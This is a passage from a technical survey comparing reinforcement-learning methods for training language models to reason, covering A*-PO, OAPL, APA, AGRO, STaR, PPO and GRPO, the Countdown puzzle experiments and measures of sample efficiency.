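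A*-PO's advantage in speed is more convincing than its advantage in accuracy. It beat PPO by nine test questions, which is within sampling error, and its accuracy was about the same as GRPO's with the 1.5B and 3B models. With a 1.5B model and much longer solutions, A*-PO took 49 hours, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO, and average accuracy was again similar. However, GRPO had only two rollouts per question in these experiments. At a 25% pass rate, 62.5% of pairs of rollouts are both right or both wrong and give no signal, so GRPO might have made better use of its rollouts with larger groups.

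Eight samples can still give a poor estimate of V*. A question with a 25% pass rate has a 10% chance of eight failures, which would make the estimate 0. In tests with 1 to 32 samples, accuracy improved with the number of samples but levelled off at about eight. Dropping the questions with no correct answer in eight attempts cut training time by 28% and slightly raised accuracy.

Brantley and colleagues prove that A*-PO approaches the best policy without special exploration, as long as the reference policy has some minimum chance of solving each question. But the proof assumes a single β, and the experiments used 1/2 to estimate V* and 0.001 in the loss. With these values, the target probability of a correct answer in the 25% example is e⁵²³ times its original probability, which no policy can reach. The method they ran is therefore closer to an ordinary policy gradient with V* as its baseline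 than to a fit to the target.

### OAPL: learning from an older copy

Large training systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. The generating copy of the model often lags several updates behind, and the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. GRPO training usually corrects for these differences by reweighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, which makes the updates noisier.

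Ritter and colleagues instead use the generating copy as the reference policy. Their method, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), works as follows:

1. Copy the current model's parameters to the generator.
2. Have the generator write a group of answers to each question, and estimate V* from the group's rewards.
3. Train the current model on these answers with A*-PO's loss, using the generator's probabilities in place of π_ref.
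4. After L updates, discard the answers and return to step 1.

The generator can keep producing samples while the model trains. The improvements compound because the reference policy is updated at every synchronization. With β = 1/2 and a perfect fit each time, a 25% pass rate would rise to 71% and then 95%. APA and A*-PO would stop at 71% because their reference policy is fixed.

In mathematics, Ritter and colleagues used OAPL with L = 50 to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking and compared the results with those of GRPO on data at most one update old. OAPL scored higher on all three sets of competition problems with one, five or ten attempts per problem. They averaged the best accuracy from each of three runs, which inflates both methods' scores. Training also remained stable with L = 100.

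The coding experiment used much older data. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each training prompt, and the researchers dropped the prompts with no correct answer. They trained on the rest for about 400 updates without refreshing the data, then generated new answers to 4,000 prompts and trained on those four times. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 answers and DeepCoder about 650,000.

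The comparison warrants caution because Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints using the same 279 test problems they report results on, and because they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%. Still, the experiment shows that training can work with a lag of hundreds of updates and no reweighting.

### The policy that the loss favours

On fresh rollouts, subtracting a different baseline from every reward does not change the average update. On older rollouts it does, according to Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*. They start by expanding the square. Up to a constant factor and terms that don't depend on the policy, minimizing the loss of A*-PO and OAPL is the same as maximizing

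$$\hat{A}\,\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

This is imitation weighted by the advantage, with a squared penalty for moving away from the policy that wrote the answers. Let ρ be the new probability of an answer divided by its old one. When training settles, every answer satisfies

$$\log\rho + \tau\rho = \frac{A}{\beta}$$

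where τ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to 1. If τ is zero, ρ is exp(A/β), as in the formula for π*. If τ is positive, ρ is smaller, especially for answers with a high advantage. Sakhi and colleagues call this *pessimism*, since the policy commits less to the few answers that happened to score well. If τ is negative, ρ is larger than exp(A/β) and small errors in the advantage can change it a lot.

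The sign of τ depends on the average of exp(A/β) over the old policy's answers, which is APA's Z. When Z is above 1, τ is positive, and when Z is below 1, τ is negative. For the question with a 25% pass rate, β = 1/2, and only one possible right answer and one wrong one, training to convergence on the old policy's answers gives:

| Advantage | Correct / wrong | Z | Pass rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
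| r − V* | +0.52 / −0.48 | 1 | 71% |
| r − average | +0.75 / −0.25 | 1.58 | 60% |
| r − average + β | +1.25 / +0.25 | 4.28 | 44% |

The middle row is APA applied to whole answers. Setting Z to 1 therefore makes APA more conservative than its stated target when the data are old. With fresh rollouts throughout, it would also reach 71%.

The top row assumes that V* is exact. OAPL estimates V* from a small group that includes the answer being scored, which pulls the baseline toward that answer's own reward. As a result, Z falls below 1. With groups of four, Z in this example is 0.91 at β = 1/2 and 0.63 at β = 0.01. This argument does not directly apply to A*-PO, which estimates V* from separate samples.

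In practice, OAPL avoids most of this problem by using two values of β, as A*-PO does. Ritter and colleagues tried 1 and 5 for estimating V*, and 0.01 and 0.001 for the loss. At a β of 5, V* for the example is 0.27, just above the average reward of 0.25. So the version they ran is close to the pessimistic middle row, though they chose the settings by trial. Sakhi and colleagues instead propose the bottom row, which needs only one β and guarantees that τ is at least 1.

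They compared their rule with OAPL's formula on Qwen3-8B, using four answers per question. At a lag of 32 updates, their rule stayed stable for β between 0.1 and 0.001, while OAPL's formula became unstable at small values. Their rule was also more stable at lags of up to 256. The experiment supports the analysis of the formula, but it doesn't show that OAPL is unstable as Ritter and colleagues ran it. Each OAPL run in the comparison used a single β, whereas Ritter and colleagues used two values and their runs were stable.

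### Related losses, and who cites APA

A method from March 2025 avoids estimating V* altogether. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, start from the fact that, for the best policy,

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is the same for every answer to a question. In the 25% example it is 0.48 for right and wrong answers alike, which is V*. Their method, AGRO (Any-Generation Reward Optimization), samples several answers and minimizes the variance of this quantity across them. The best policy has zero variance wherever the answers come from, so one loss covers both fresh and old data.

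Tang and colleagues tested AGRO with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH. On fresh rollouts, the basic version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty, as the theory predicts, and both improved test performance by about 4%. A second version, which also accounts for how changing the policy changes the answers it samples, improved test performance by 7%.

A few months earlier, *Improving Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Direct Advantage Policy Optimization. The method is a partial exception here because it keeps a value network and scores reasoning steps instead of whole answers. It trains the value network first and then freezes it, so the policy and value networks don't learn from each other while both are changing. To train the value network, the researchers sampled 16 completions from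 each step of selected solutions and recorded how many were correct. The policy then learned from several alternative next steps at each point, each with an advantage equal to its predicted value minus the average for the alternatives. The loss is APA's, again without the normalizer.

The same kind of loss has been used well beyond academic experiments.

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models, including k1.5 and K2, with what *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) identifies as APA's loss. Ritter and colleagues note that Kimi K2 uses the group's average reward as its baseline in place of V*. *EMA Policy Gradient* points out that this baseline omits a KL term. In the 25% example, V* is 0.48, which is the target policy's pass rate of 0.71 minus a KL penalty of 0.23. The average reward starts below V*, at 0.25, and would end above it, at 0.71, if training reached the target policy.

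*EMA Policy Gradient* cites the APA paper, but Brantley, Liu, Sakhi and their colleagues do not. Ritter and colleagues cite only the later paper on Starling-7B, as an example of treating V* as a constant. Brantley and colleagues trace their idea to AggreVaTe, an older method that learns from an expert's advantages. Tang and colleagues build on DRO, a 2024 method that learns V* together with the policy. Several groups seem to have reached the squared error independently, which is unsurprising because it follows in a few lines from the formula for the best policy.

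### Training on stored answers

APA barely improved on supervised finetuning when Zhu and colleagues used it to train on stored chat responses. *EMA Policy Gradient* credits APA and Kimi with showing that the squared-error loss works off-policy without correction. The evidence supports this for several updates on a recent batch, but not for a fixed dataset from another source.

Including V* removes one possible cause of the failure. If V* is exact, the best policy has zero loss on any set of answers, so the target does not depend on the mix of right and wrong answers in the data. APA's loss omits V*, so its target changes with the mix. In the 25% example, training with APA's loss leads to a pass rate of 60% if the data are the reference policy's own answers, but 66% if half of the stored answers are correct.

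But the normalizer is probably not the main cause, because Liu and colleagues got good results from stored data without it. Their method raised the MATH score of Llama 3.1 8B from 49.4% to 53.6%. It also raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, from 83.4% to 84.9%. They prove that the loss improves the policy whenever improvement is possible, even though its targets don't sum to 1. For the proof, they assume exact advantages and data that give every possible step some probability.

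The source of the data differs more clearly. The stored answers in these experiments came from the model itself or a recent copy, so they covered the kind of text the model was likely to write. Zhu and colleagues used responses from an existing dataset and attributed APA's failure to the mismatch between the data and the policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation.

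*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* argues that squared-loss methods can learn from a batch collected in advance without reweighting, because the relevant error is measured on answers from the policy that generated the batch.

Training on fresh data still helps. Liu and colleagues raised Skywork-Math's score on MATH from 41.9% to 46.9% in a first round, then to 50.5% in a second round that used new answers from the improved model. Tang and colleagues trained only on the starting model's answers and found that AGRO did better than a policy gradient with a KL penalty. Without any penalty, performance collapsed as training continued. They warn that even AGRO can become unstable when the data are very old.

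None of these experiments trains on responses written by people or unrelated models, the setting in which APA failed. Ritter and colleagues leave training on human data to future work.

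## STaR and APA on the same task: the Countdown experiment

In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi and colleagues trained the same small language model separately with STaR and APA on Countdown, a number puzzle named after a television game show. Both runs ended with the same test, so their results can be compared more directly than results from separate papers.

### The puzzle

A Countdown problem consists of several numbers and a target. Each move replaces two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient, and the player has to reach the target using every starting number exactly once. In an example from *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the numbers are 2, 3 and 5 and the target is 10. One solution is to add 2 and 3 to get 5, then add the other 5. Multiplying 2 by 5 also gives 10, but it isn't a solution because it leaves the 3 unused.

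Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers and targets between 10 and 100. The first move has 24 options (six pairs of numbers and four operations), the second has 12 and the last has 4, so there are 1,152 possible sequences.

Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, give this example of a search for 25 from the numbers 56, 58, 15 and 8:

1. Subtract 56 from 58 to get 2. The numbers are now 15, 8 and 2.
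2. Multiply 8 by 2 to get 16. The search tries 15 + 16 = 31 and 16 − 15 = 1. Neither is 25, so this is a dead end.
3. Return to 15, 8 and 2. Multiply 15 by 2 to get 30. The search tries 30 − 8 = 22 and 8 + 30 = 38, another dead end.
4. Return to 15, 8 and 2 again. Add 15 and 8 to get 23, then add 2 to get 25.

The search goes through nine operations to find a solution that has three. Stream of Search is a format for writing the whole search as plain text, with a line for each operation tried, each return to an earlier state and each comparison with the target.

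Researchers still use Countdown as a testbed. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses a harder version with six numbers and targets from 100 to 999, and adds a special token to mark each return.

### Learning from searches

Gandhi and colleagues generated training data with 12 simple search strategies. Some follow one branch to its end before trying the next, while others keep several branches open at each level. Each strategy ranks states by one of two rules of thumb, either how close the sum of the remaining numbers is to the target (the "sum" rule) or how close the state is to one of the target's factors (the "multiply" rule).

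The strategies skip branches that look unpromising. This keeps most transcripts within the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, but sometimes a skipped branch contains the answer. Only about 57% of the 500,000 transcripts ended in a solution.

The researchers trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on all the transcripts, including the failures, and it solved 51.27% of new problems. They trained a second model for the same number of steps on correct solutions to all 500,000 problems that showed no searching, and it solved 25.73%.

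The search model had an advantage in this comparison because it can try dozens of possibilities in one response, while the other model gets a single attempt. Moon and colleagues also found errors in the other model's training data. When a problem included the same number twice, the code sometimes removed both copies after a step that used only one.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared a 17-million-parameter model trained on searches with another of the same size trained on direct solutions, using equal compute. The direct-solution model could sample many solutions to each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct. This model consistently did better on Countdown, but the search model did better on Sudoku, which needs much longer chains of decisions.

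Qin and colleagues found that the search model had copied inefficient search patterns from the program that generated its training transcripts. Larger models trained on the same Countdown searches did no better, apparently because the program solved only 57% of the problems. Rewarding correct answers might therefore help by letting a model depart from the searches it had learned to imitate.

### The two training runs

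For STaR, the model searched for solutions to its training problems at a temperature of 0.8 until it had 100,000 correct transcripts. Gandhi and colleagues finetuned the original search model on these transcripts for 20,000 steps, or about 19 passes through the data, and repeated the cycle. They did not use rationalization. Accuracy stopped rising after three rounds.

For APA, they used a copy of the model as the value network and rewarded both correctness and short transcripts. They chose APA over PPO because they considered it more stable and less sensitive to its settings. They set λ to 2, 20 times the value Zhu and colleagues mostly used, so the policy had to stay much closer to its reference.

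After about 4,000 steps, accuracy on the validation problems (a separate set used to monitor progress) stopped improving. Gandhi and colleagues then replaced the reference policy with the current policy and continued training. They did this three times, after which they saw no further improvement.

### Why replacing the reference policy helps

APA's target for each token is a multiple of the token's probability under the reference policy. If the reward for a correct transcript is about 1 and λ is 2, the target can be at most about exp(1/2) ≈ 1.65 times that probability. Once the policy reaches its targets, more training with the same reference achieves little. Updating the reference allows further increases, because the same limit then applies to the new, higher probabilities.

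The effect is easiest to calculate when a whole transcript y counts as one action. If π₀ is the original reference and each stage of training converges, then after k stages

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

This is the policy a single stage would reach with λ/k. Three replacements make four stages, so a λ of 2 acts like a λ of 0.5. For a problem the model initially solves half the time, the limit on its success rate is 62% in the first stage, then 73%, 82% and 88% in the next three. The published APA works on tokens, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

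Lowering λ gradually should have the same result, but Gandhi and colleagues found that replacing the reference policy was more stable. This may be because APA omits the normalizer, and this omission would cause about 16 times as much error at λ = 0.5 as at λ = 2. Training in several stages at a high λ avoids that error, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in stability.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on summarization, using GRPO and a learned reward model. They scored the results with a larger reward model. For a 1-billion-parameter model, replacing the reference every 200 steps raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1%. Weakening the KL penalty on a matching schedule helped less. For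 one of the four models they tested, replacing the reference made almost no difference.

One argument for training with replacement is that it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. That would not matter for Countdown, where a program can check every answer exactly. The Countdown results therefore support the technique, but it may not have helped for the same reason it helped APA.

Larger training runs with correctness rewards have also used the technique. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers observed that the KL penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and slowed learning. When validation scores levelled off or fell, they replaced the reference policy and reset the optimizer's running averages. Scores began to rise again after the first reset, with no other change to the setup. Later resets often coincided with other changes, such as more rollouts per problem, so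 their effect is harder to judge.

### What each method changed

Gandhi and colleagues tested each model on 10,000 problems with targets from the training data but new starting numbers, and on another 10,000 with targets that were not in the training data.

| | Before | STaR | APA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar targets | 51.3% | 55.6% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy, new targets | 49.0% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
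| States explored in a correct transcript, familiar targets | 75.0 | 66.2 | 64.7 |
| Arithmetic errors per transcript, familiar targets | 2.25 | 1.93 | 0.67 |
| Jumps to a state that the search had not reached, per transcript, familiar targets | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Both methods helped by similar amounts. With 10,000 test problems, each accuracy has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so APA's 0.9-point lead does not show that it is better. That margin accounts only for the choice of test problems, and a second training run could have turned out differently.

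Even a larger lead would be hard to attribute to the update rule. APA's reward included length, whereas STaR's filter checked only correctness. Moon and colleagues count 64,000 rollouts in total for APA, but STaR must have needed roughly 200,000 in each round, since the model solved only about half the problems it attempted. The experiment also used only one small model, trained only on Countdown, so the ranking might change for a large pretrained model or a different task.

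STaR and APA differ more clearly in their errors than in their accuracies. APA removed about 70% of the arithmetic errors and STaR only 14%, as one would expect from how they treat mistakes. A search can make an arithmetic error on one branch, backtrack, and still find the answer on another. STaR then trains on the error too, whereas APA can make it less likely. STaR also tripled the rate of jumps to states the search had not reached, though these jumps remained rare.

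APA's model made about a third as many arithmetic errors as STaR's but solved only slightly more problems, so most failures probably have another cause, such as reaching the length limit before finding the answer.

Training also changed how the models searched. Gandhi and colleagues measured how many states each model's searches shared with those of the original strategies. Both finetuned models shifted toward states that the "multiply" rule favours. The APA model's searches also overlapped less with the original strategies overall than they had before finetuning, which suggests that it was searching in ways that none of those strategies did.

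The finetuned models solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems for which the original programs' transcripts had ended without a solution. Each transcript came from only one of the 12 strategies, so another strategy might have solved the problem. The models solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the strategies could solve.

The 4% is better evidence that the models had gone beyond their training data. But these problems were hard only for strategies that skip branches, since a program that tried all 1,152 sequences would solve every one that has a solution. They also came from the training set, so some may have been among the problems the models practised on. One experiment on Countdown cannot settle whether such training produces new abilities in general.

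### Repeating the experiment with PPO and GRPO

Moon and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO in place of APA, starting from a similar model trained on the original data. With 25,600 rollouts and a fixed reference policy, they reached 56.3% accuracy on familiar targets, almost the same as with APA. They also found APA cumbersome because choosing each new reference policy means saving and testing many versions of the model.

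A second version of PPO treated each line of the search, rather than each token, as one action. The value network then made predictions only at the ends of lines, which reduced the number of steps between an early decision and the final reward by more than 95%. Accuracy rose to 60.2%. For long transcripts with one reward at the end, estimating advantages well may therefore matter more than the choice between PPO and APA.

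The choice of model mattered about as much as either finetuning method. When Moon and colleagues replaced the original GPT-Neo model with a GPT-2 model of the same size, accuracy before any finetuning rose 4 points, from 53.5% to 57.5%. STaR had added 4.3 points in the original experiment.

The experiment also tested whether the gains from STaR and PPO add together. Running STaR first made PPO more stable and kept the policy closer to the reference policy, but final accuracy was about the same as with PPO alone.

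Correct solutions helped more when used as hints. The search model solved 73% of the training problems when the prompt included the first correct step, and 92% when it included two. But the more steps the prompt included, the less the transcript resembled what the model would write itself, which is also a problem with STaR's rationalization.

Moon and colleagues therefore inserted the hint into a failed search. Their method puts the correct next step in place of one of the branches the model tried, deletes everything after it, and lets the model continue from there. Training on the successful results gave accuracy about 7 points higher than STaR. Adding PPO raised accuracy to 74.8%, compared with 65.1% for PPO without this training.

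Qin and colleagues got a large improvement from GRPO without hints. Their 17-million-parameter search model solved nearly 70% of 200 test problems, although the program that generated its training transcripts had solved only 57% of the problems it was given. GRPO used the same problems as the earlier training, so the improvement did not come from new ones. The researchers counted the dead ends in each search and confirmed that the model no longer followed the original program closely.

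### Which habits the starting model needs

All of these models had learned to search before reinforcement learning began. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary pretrained models in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. The paper's subtitle is *Four Habits of Highly Effective STaRs*, but the experiments used PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for the right format.

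Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, were trained in the same way for 250 steps. Both started with low scores on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen's responses became much longer after about 30 steps, and its accuracy rose at the same time.

To explain the gap, the researchers used another language model to count four habits in the responses:

- Verification is checking a result, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high".
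- Backtracking is giving up on an approach and trying another.
- Subgoal setting is choosing an intermediate result to aim for.
- Backward chaining is working from the target toward the starting numbers.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than the smaller Llama. Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the smaller Llama but still seldom backtracked. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what appears in the model's own rollouts, so a model that never backtracks gets no reward for doing it.

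To teach Llama the missing habits, the researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, and finetuned Llama on 1,000 of them before starting PPO. When the examples included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. When they included all four habits, PPO strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

Extra length alone did not help. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples contained no reasoning or had placeholder text filling the space of the reasoning. Examples with the right habits but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones, although STaR's filter would have discarded them.

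This is strong evidence that the starting model's habits affect how much it can learn from correctness rewards. But it does not fully separate the habits from everything else in the examples, because even Claude's failed solutions, unlike the placeholder text, show Llama how to work through a Countdown problem.

Another experiment partly addresses this objection. Gandhi and colleagues selected ordinary mathematical texts that showed the four habits and had a language model rewrite them as questions, reasoning and answers. They prepared a second set from texts that showed few of the habits. Each set contained 8.3 million tokens, and neither consisted of Countdown problems. After further pretraining on the first set, Llama improved under PPO about as much as Qwen did, but it improved little after further pretraining on the second.

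The findings may also explain why Koh and colleagues could not get this Llama model to improve with STaR. But which habits are useful probably depends on the task. Solving Countdown takes trial and error, so backtracking is especially valuable, and the researchers expect other habits to matter in programming or creative writing.

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) used the same two model families and a similar design in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. They finetuned the models on reasoning written either as a conversation between several viewpoints or as a monologue, then trained them on Countdown with rewards for accuracy and format. The models finetuned on conversations improved faster. Even without such examples, a pretrained model began to question itself and switch viewpoints more often when rewarded only for accuracy and format. The conversations helped most clearly early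 in training, so they may speed up learning more than they raise final accuracy.

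## Counting samples: how efficient the methods are

In the Countdown experiment, APA and STaR reached similar accuracy, but APA used about 64,000 rollouts in total and STaR roughly 200,000 in each of three rounds. By that count, APA was much more efficient. Other counts can give other answers, because researchers use "sample efficiency" for at least five things:

- Labelled problems: how many problems with known answers the method needs.
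- Rollouts: how many attempts the model has to generate.
- Gradient steps: how many times training changes the parameters.
- Computing time: how long the run takes on given hardware.
- KL efficiency: how much reward the policy gains for a given KL divergence from its starting point.

Suppose two methods both raise a model's accuracy to 50%. Method A trains on 100 problems and attempts each one 500 times, which makes 50,000 rollouts. Method B trains on 5,000 problems and attempts each one four times, which makes 20,000. If each problem costs $1 to write and each rollout costs a cent, A costs $600 and B costs $5,200. If the problems come free from an existing dataset, A costs $500 and B costs $200.

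Counting gradient steps can leave out most of the compute a method uses. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) compares an off-policy method called POPO with DAPO, a version of GRPO that samples extra problems and drops those whose attempts are all correct or all wrong. Both learned much faster per training step than the other methods in the comparison, but that measure doesn't count the rollouts that DAPO generates and drops. POPO typically needed only 30% as many rollouts as DAPO for comparable results.

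The amount of arithmetic doesn't reliably predict running time either. The methods in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) generate rollouts from several variants of a model. They need almost the same number of operations per step as ordinary training but take about 1.5 times as long, because current software is slow at sampling from several models at once.

### How few problems are enough

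Reinforcement learning can substantially improve a model using very few labelled problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem improved its average performance by 17.8%, and four problems worked as well as a set of about 1,200. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, one problem gave a gain of 6.9% and four gave 9.4%, leaving a larger gap to the full set. Using fewer problems reduces the labels needed but not the rollouts, because the model still has to attempt the same problem repeatedly.

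A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem, so most of the gain must come from skills it already had. Some of the gain may come only from formatting. When Chaudhry ran GRPO with a reward for stating any final answer, right or wrong, the model's average accuracy on sampled attempts rose from 42.5% to 60.3%, although its greedy accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%.

How much a model can learn from a few problems also depends on its pretraining. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training several model families on between 8 and 2,048 randomly chosen problems. The main contrast was between models with strong pretraining in the subject and those without it. After further pretraining on mathematics, Llama responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen did, which fits what Gandhi and colleagues found on Countdown.

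The difficulty of the problems also affects sample efficiency. According to Chaudhry, *Learning from Less* (2026) found that GRPO was up to five times as sample-efficient with problems of mixed difficulty as with easy ones. In Chaudhry's own experiment, rejection-sampling finetuning (RFT) gained 3.7 points from mixed problems and GRPO gained 4.4, but GRPO's results on easy problems varied too much between runs for its gain to be conclusive.

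### APA's claim against PPO

Zhu and colleagues report that APA consistently scores higher than PPO when both train on the same number of samples and control KL divergence to the same degree.

The runs were also small. In the helpfulness and harmlessness experiments, each round used 64 responses of at most 128 tokens. The model trained on them twice, updating only its last two layers. If each of the 20,000 steps was one gradient update, the 125M model trained on about 80,000 responses and the 6B model on 10,000.

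APA's advantage in sample efficiency depends on PPO's KL penalty. In the single 125M run without the penalty, PPO did at least as well per sample, and APA did better only per unit of KL. That run also weakens Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that PPO needs more samples because it has to reconstruct the sampling policy from limited data. PPO still had to do this without the penalty, and it learned just as efficiently as APA.

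KL efficiency matters most when the policy could exploit a reward model. When answers can be checked reliably, PPO with a weak KL penalty or none is the fairer comparison. On Countdown, PPO nearly matched APA's accuracy with less than half as many rollouts, though it started from a slightly different model. The claim that APA is more efficient therefore has support for preference training with small models, but very little for problems with checkable answers.

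### Expert iteration and PPO on word problems

The main older comparison of imitation and PPO under correctness rewards is the one by Havrilla and colleagues. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of mathematical word problems. Each cell gives the greedy accuracy of the 7B model and then the 13B model:

| Test and starting point | Before | Expert iteration | PPO |
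|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after supervised finetuning | 41% / 48% | 48% / 53% | 44% / 51% |
| GSM8K, pretrained model | 5% / 3% | 31% / 40% | 32% / 41% |
| SVAMP, pretrained model | 6% / 5% | 58% / 69% | 44% / 51% |

Starting from the finetuned models, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 rollouts. Expert iteration used roughly ten times as many rollouts in about the same time and ended with higher accuracy.

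Much of the difference in rollouts came from expert iteration drawing 96 solutions per problem in every round. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so one round takes about 700,000 rollouts. Starting from the pretrained model, Havrilla and colleagues cut the number to four per problem, or about 30,000 rollouts a round. Expert iteration then took more rounds but far fewer rollouts overall, about the same number as PPO. Its accuracy was a few points lower than with 96 samples. Havrilla and colleagues did not repeat this test with the finetuned models, but they expected a similar reduction.

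The small loss makes sense. If a model solves a problem half the time, four attempts produce at least one correct solution 94% of the time, so the other 92 add little except variety. The extra attempts matter for hard problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, four attempts produce a correct solution only 8% of the time, while 96 attempts produce one 86% of the time.

On SVAMP, the two methods improved at a similar rate per rollout, but expert iteration kept improving for longer and finished 14 and 18 points ahead. On GSM8K, rewards from a network trained to predict correctness let both methods learn from fewer rollouts.

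PPO often needs far fewer samples than expert iteration when it trains a network from scratch. Havrilla and colleagues think PPO lost this advantage because a pretrained model can already produce most of the solutions either method finds, so neither has to explore much. That could change on harder problems with longer solutions.

### Longer solutions and fresher samples

Xiong and colleagues compared the methods on a much larger collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. Their imitation method, RAFT, samples four solutions per problem, finetunes the current model on the correct ones and repeats. It is close to STaR with more samples, no hints and no restarts. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests:

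| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Longer solutions did not give PPO or GRPO a large advantage here. RAFT nearly matched PPO, and RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO.

RAFT and GRPO both used 4,096 rollouts per iteration. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, or 410,000 rollouts, but then slowed down, and GRPO overtook it. Even when counting only rollouts, which method is more efficient can therefore depend on the accuracy you want. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a rapid loss of variety in the model's solutions. With Llama, they raised the clipping limit on probability increases from 20% to 28% per batch, which preserved more variety and improved results later in training.

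The gap may be wider for larger models. In *NFT*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also compared imitation (training on correct answers alone) with DAPO, using new rollouts in every iteration. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, imitation averaged 48.3% accuracy on six tests and DAPO averaged 51.2%. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the averages were 52.8% and 59.9%. They suggest that larger models memorize correct answers easily and are limited more by how well they learn from mistakes. But only the smaller model had specialized pretraining in mathematics, so size is not the only difference between the two. Even with the larger model, imitation produced nearly 80% of the gain from the paper's own best method.

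Chaudhry found a much larger gap in 2026, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and at most 100 training problems. On the mixed set, the budgets and results were:

| | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts generated | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Rollouts used for training | 7,961 | 19,200 |
| Tokens trained on | 15.9 million | 23.0 million |
| Gradient steps | 1,992 | 300 |
| Test accuracy | 69.6% | 78.8% |

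RFT took more than six times as many gradient steps as GRPO and still scored 9.2 points lower. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chaudhry ran 27 trials to choose settings for RFT but used an existing GRPO recipe almost unchanged. The true gap may be larger, because more of GRPO's answers hit the length limit and were counted as wrong.

The results probably differ in large part because RAFT trains on new rollouts from the current model in every iteration, whereas this version of RFT sampled only once, from the base model, and trained on the same solutions several times. Even the three-round version of RFT, which Chaudhry ran on a selected set of problems, closed only about 30% of the gap to GRPO.

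Several differences between the methods could explain the rest of the gap. GRPO drew new samples 300 times instead of three, learned from wrong answers, had a higher learning rate and generated more rollouts on that set. No run gave RFT new samples at every step, so the results don't separate the effect of new samples from the effect of learning from wrong answers. Expert iteration also trailed PPO in the *Echo Chamber* study. Filtering and imitation can come close to GRPO if the model samples often from a large set of problems, but they fall well short with a single batch from a small set.

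### What wrong answers add

STaR discards every wrong rollout, and on hard problems that is most of them. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, measured what this wastes. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and used these to finetune two 7-billion-parameter models. They compared three ways of using the same problems:

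- Imitating the solutions by GPT-4 and Gemini was the baseline.
- Imitating the model's own correct solutions, up to four per problem, worked as well as having twice as many problems.
- Also using the model's wrong solutions, with the mistake located in each, worked as well as having eight times as many.

The model's own solutions were better training data than those of stronger models, just as Singh and colleagues had found them better than human solutions. Even with one solution per problem, training on them gave results more than a percentage point better. Adding more solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it raised the error rate. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to bad steps in solutions whose final answers were correct.

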